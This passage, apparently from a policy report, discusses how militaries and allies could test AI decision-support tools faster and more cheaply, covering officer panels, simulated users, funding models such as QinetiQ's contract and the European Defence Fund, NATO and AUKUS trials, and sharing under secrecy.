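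| Arrangement | Days to test a version | Days the headquarters uses it with results |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 | 30 of 90 |
| AI cuts preparation and analysis to 3 days in total | 33 | 57 of 90 |
| The same, with a standing panel of officers | 13 | 77 of 90 |

The standing panel saves almost as much time as the automation and requires no new technology, only that commanders release officers on a fixed schedule, which a service chief could order. The panel's members should rotate regularly, because officers who test one tool for a year will know its faults better than a typical user does.

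More accurate tools will make the bottleneck worse. If the tool is right 99% of the time, each of the 86 officers in the earlier trial would have to review 1,000 recommendations instead of 100. At ten minutes each, that would take about four working weeks per officer and around seven person-years for the whole trial.

Simulated officers could replace real ones in some tests. A language model playing a tired captain, for example, could find confusing buttons or missing information on the screen. But it can't show how often real captains miss errors until somebody has compared it with them. The correction formula for the drone applies here too. Simulated officers can add a lot to a small trial if they miss the same errors as the real ones, but they add little if they only match the average error rate.

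Testers can also reuse results from earlier trials with officers, though with more care. Suppose a new version of the tool gives the same output, on the same screen, for 95 of 100 old cases. Officers would probably respond to those 95 much as they did before, so the new trial can concentrate on cases like the other five. Their responses may differ, however, if their general trust in the tool has changed since the last trial, so testers should repeat some of the unchanged cases to check for this.

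### What allies pay for and share

European governments use different funding models, though none seems to publish how much it spends in total on testing military AI. Britain pays one company, QinetiQ, to run many of its test ranges under a long contract. In 2025 it extended the contract by five years, to 2033, in a deal worth £1.54 billion that covers all kinds of testing, not only AI. A long contract lets the company hire and train people without waiting for each year's budget. But it makes the government dependent on one supplier, and the government could lose expertise and data if the relationship breaks down.

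Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million, tests commercial models for the civilian government. Its results should interest any armed force that builds on those models, but they don't show how a model performs when an officer uses it with a classified sensor feed.

The European Defence Fund began with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. It normally covers up to 20% of the cost of a prototype but up to 80% of the cost of testing, qualifying and certifying a product. The higher rate encourages companies to do more testing, but it also gives them a reason to describe building work as testing, so the fund's auditors need to be able to distinguish the two.

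NATO shares facilities more than money. Its innovation accelerator, DIANA, had 182 affiliated test centres in 28 countries by March 2024. Companies in the programme start with grants of about €100,000, which might pay for laboratory tests but not for a $500,000 trial with officers. A clause in the House's 2027 bill would let the Secretary fund DIANA without going through the research and engineering chief, but it adds no money.

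AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has run joint tests. At Upavon in southern England in April 2023, the three countries' drones searched for military targets together. Engineers retrained the AI models during flight and exchanged them between countries. Later that year, in Australia, the partners tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack. There seems to be no public budget for either trial. In January 2026, *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* (Smith, 2026) reported that the United States and a wider group of allies had tested teams of human operators and machines together.

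Allies can easily share methods, test software and public benchmarks. Test ranges are also easy to share, apart from the scheduling, and let allies find out whether a tool fails in Norwegian snow or Australian dust before they use it in a war. But the American side of this work may be short of people. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was co-chairing NATO's working group on AI assurance, according to HigherGov, and the division's budget line has since ended.

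Secrecy makes it hard for allies to share the most useful evidence. An enemy who learned the conditions in which a targeting tool fails could work out how to hide from it. Labelled images can reveal how good a satellite is, and a model of an enemy radar can reveal how the information behind it was obtained. Vendors' contracts and export rules also limit sharing. Since September 2024 an American exemption has let a lot of defence technology go to Britain and Australia without a licence, but some technologies are still excluded.

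Governments can avoid some of this by moving the model instead of the data. Britain could run the American tool on secret British images in its own secure facility and send back only the error rate for each type of weather. The Americans would learn whether the tool works with British sensors without seeing the images. Britain should limit the number of runs, because a vendor that gets a score after every small change can gradually tune its model to the hidden cases.

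Countries may gain the most by pooling officers. A trial that needs 86 officers is a burden for one country, but three countries could provide 29 each. Officers from different countries may rely on the tool differently, so researchers should assign officers from every country to both displays and report results for each country as well as for all of them together.
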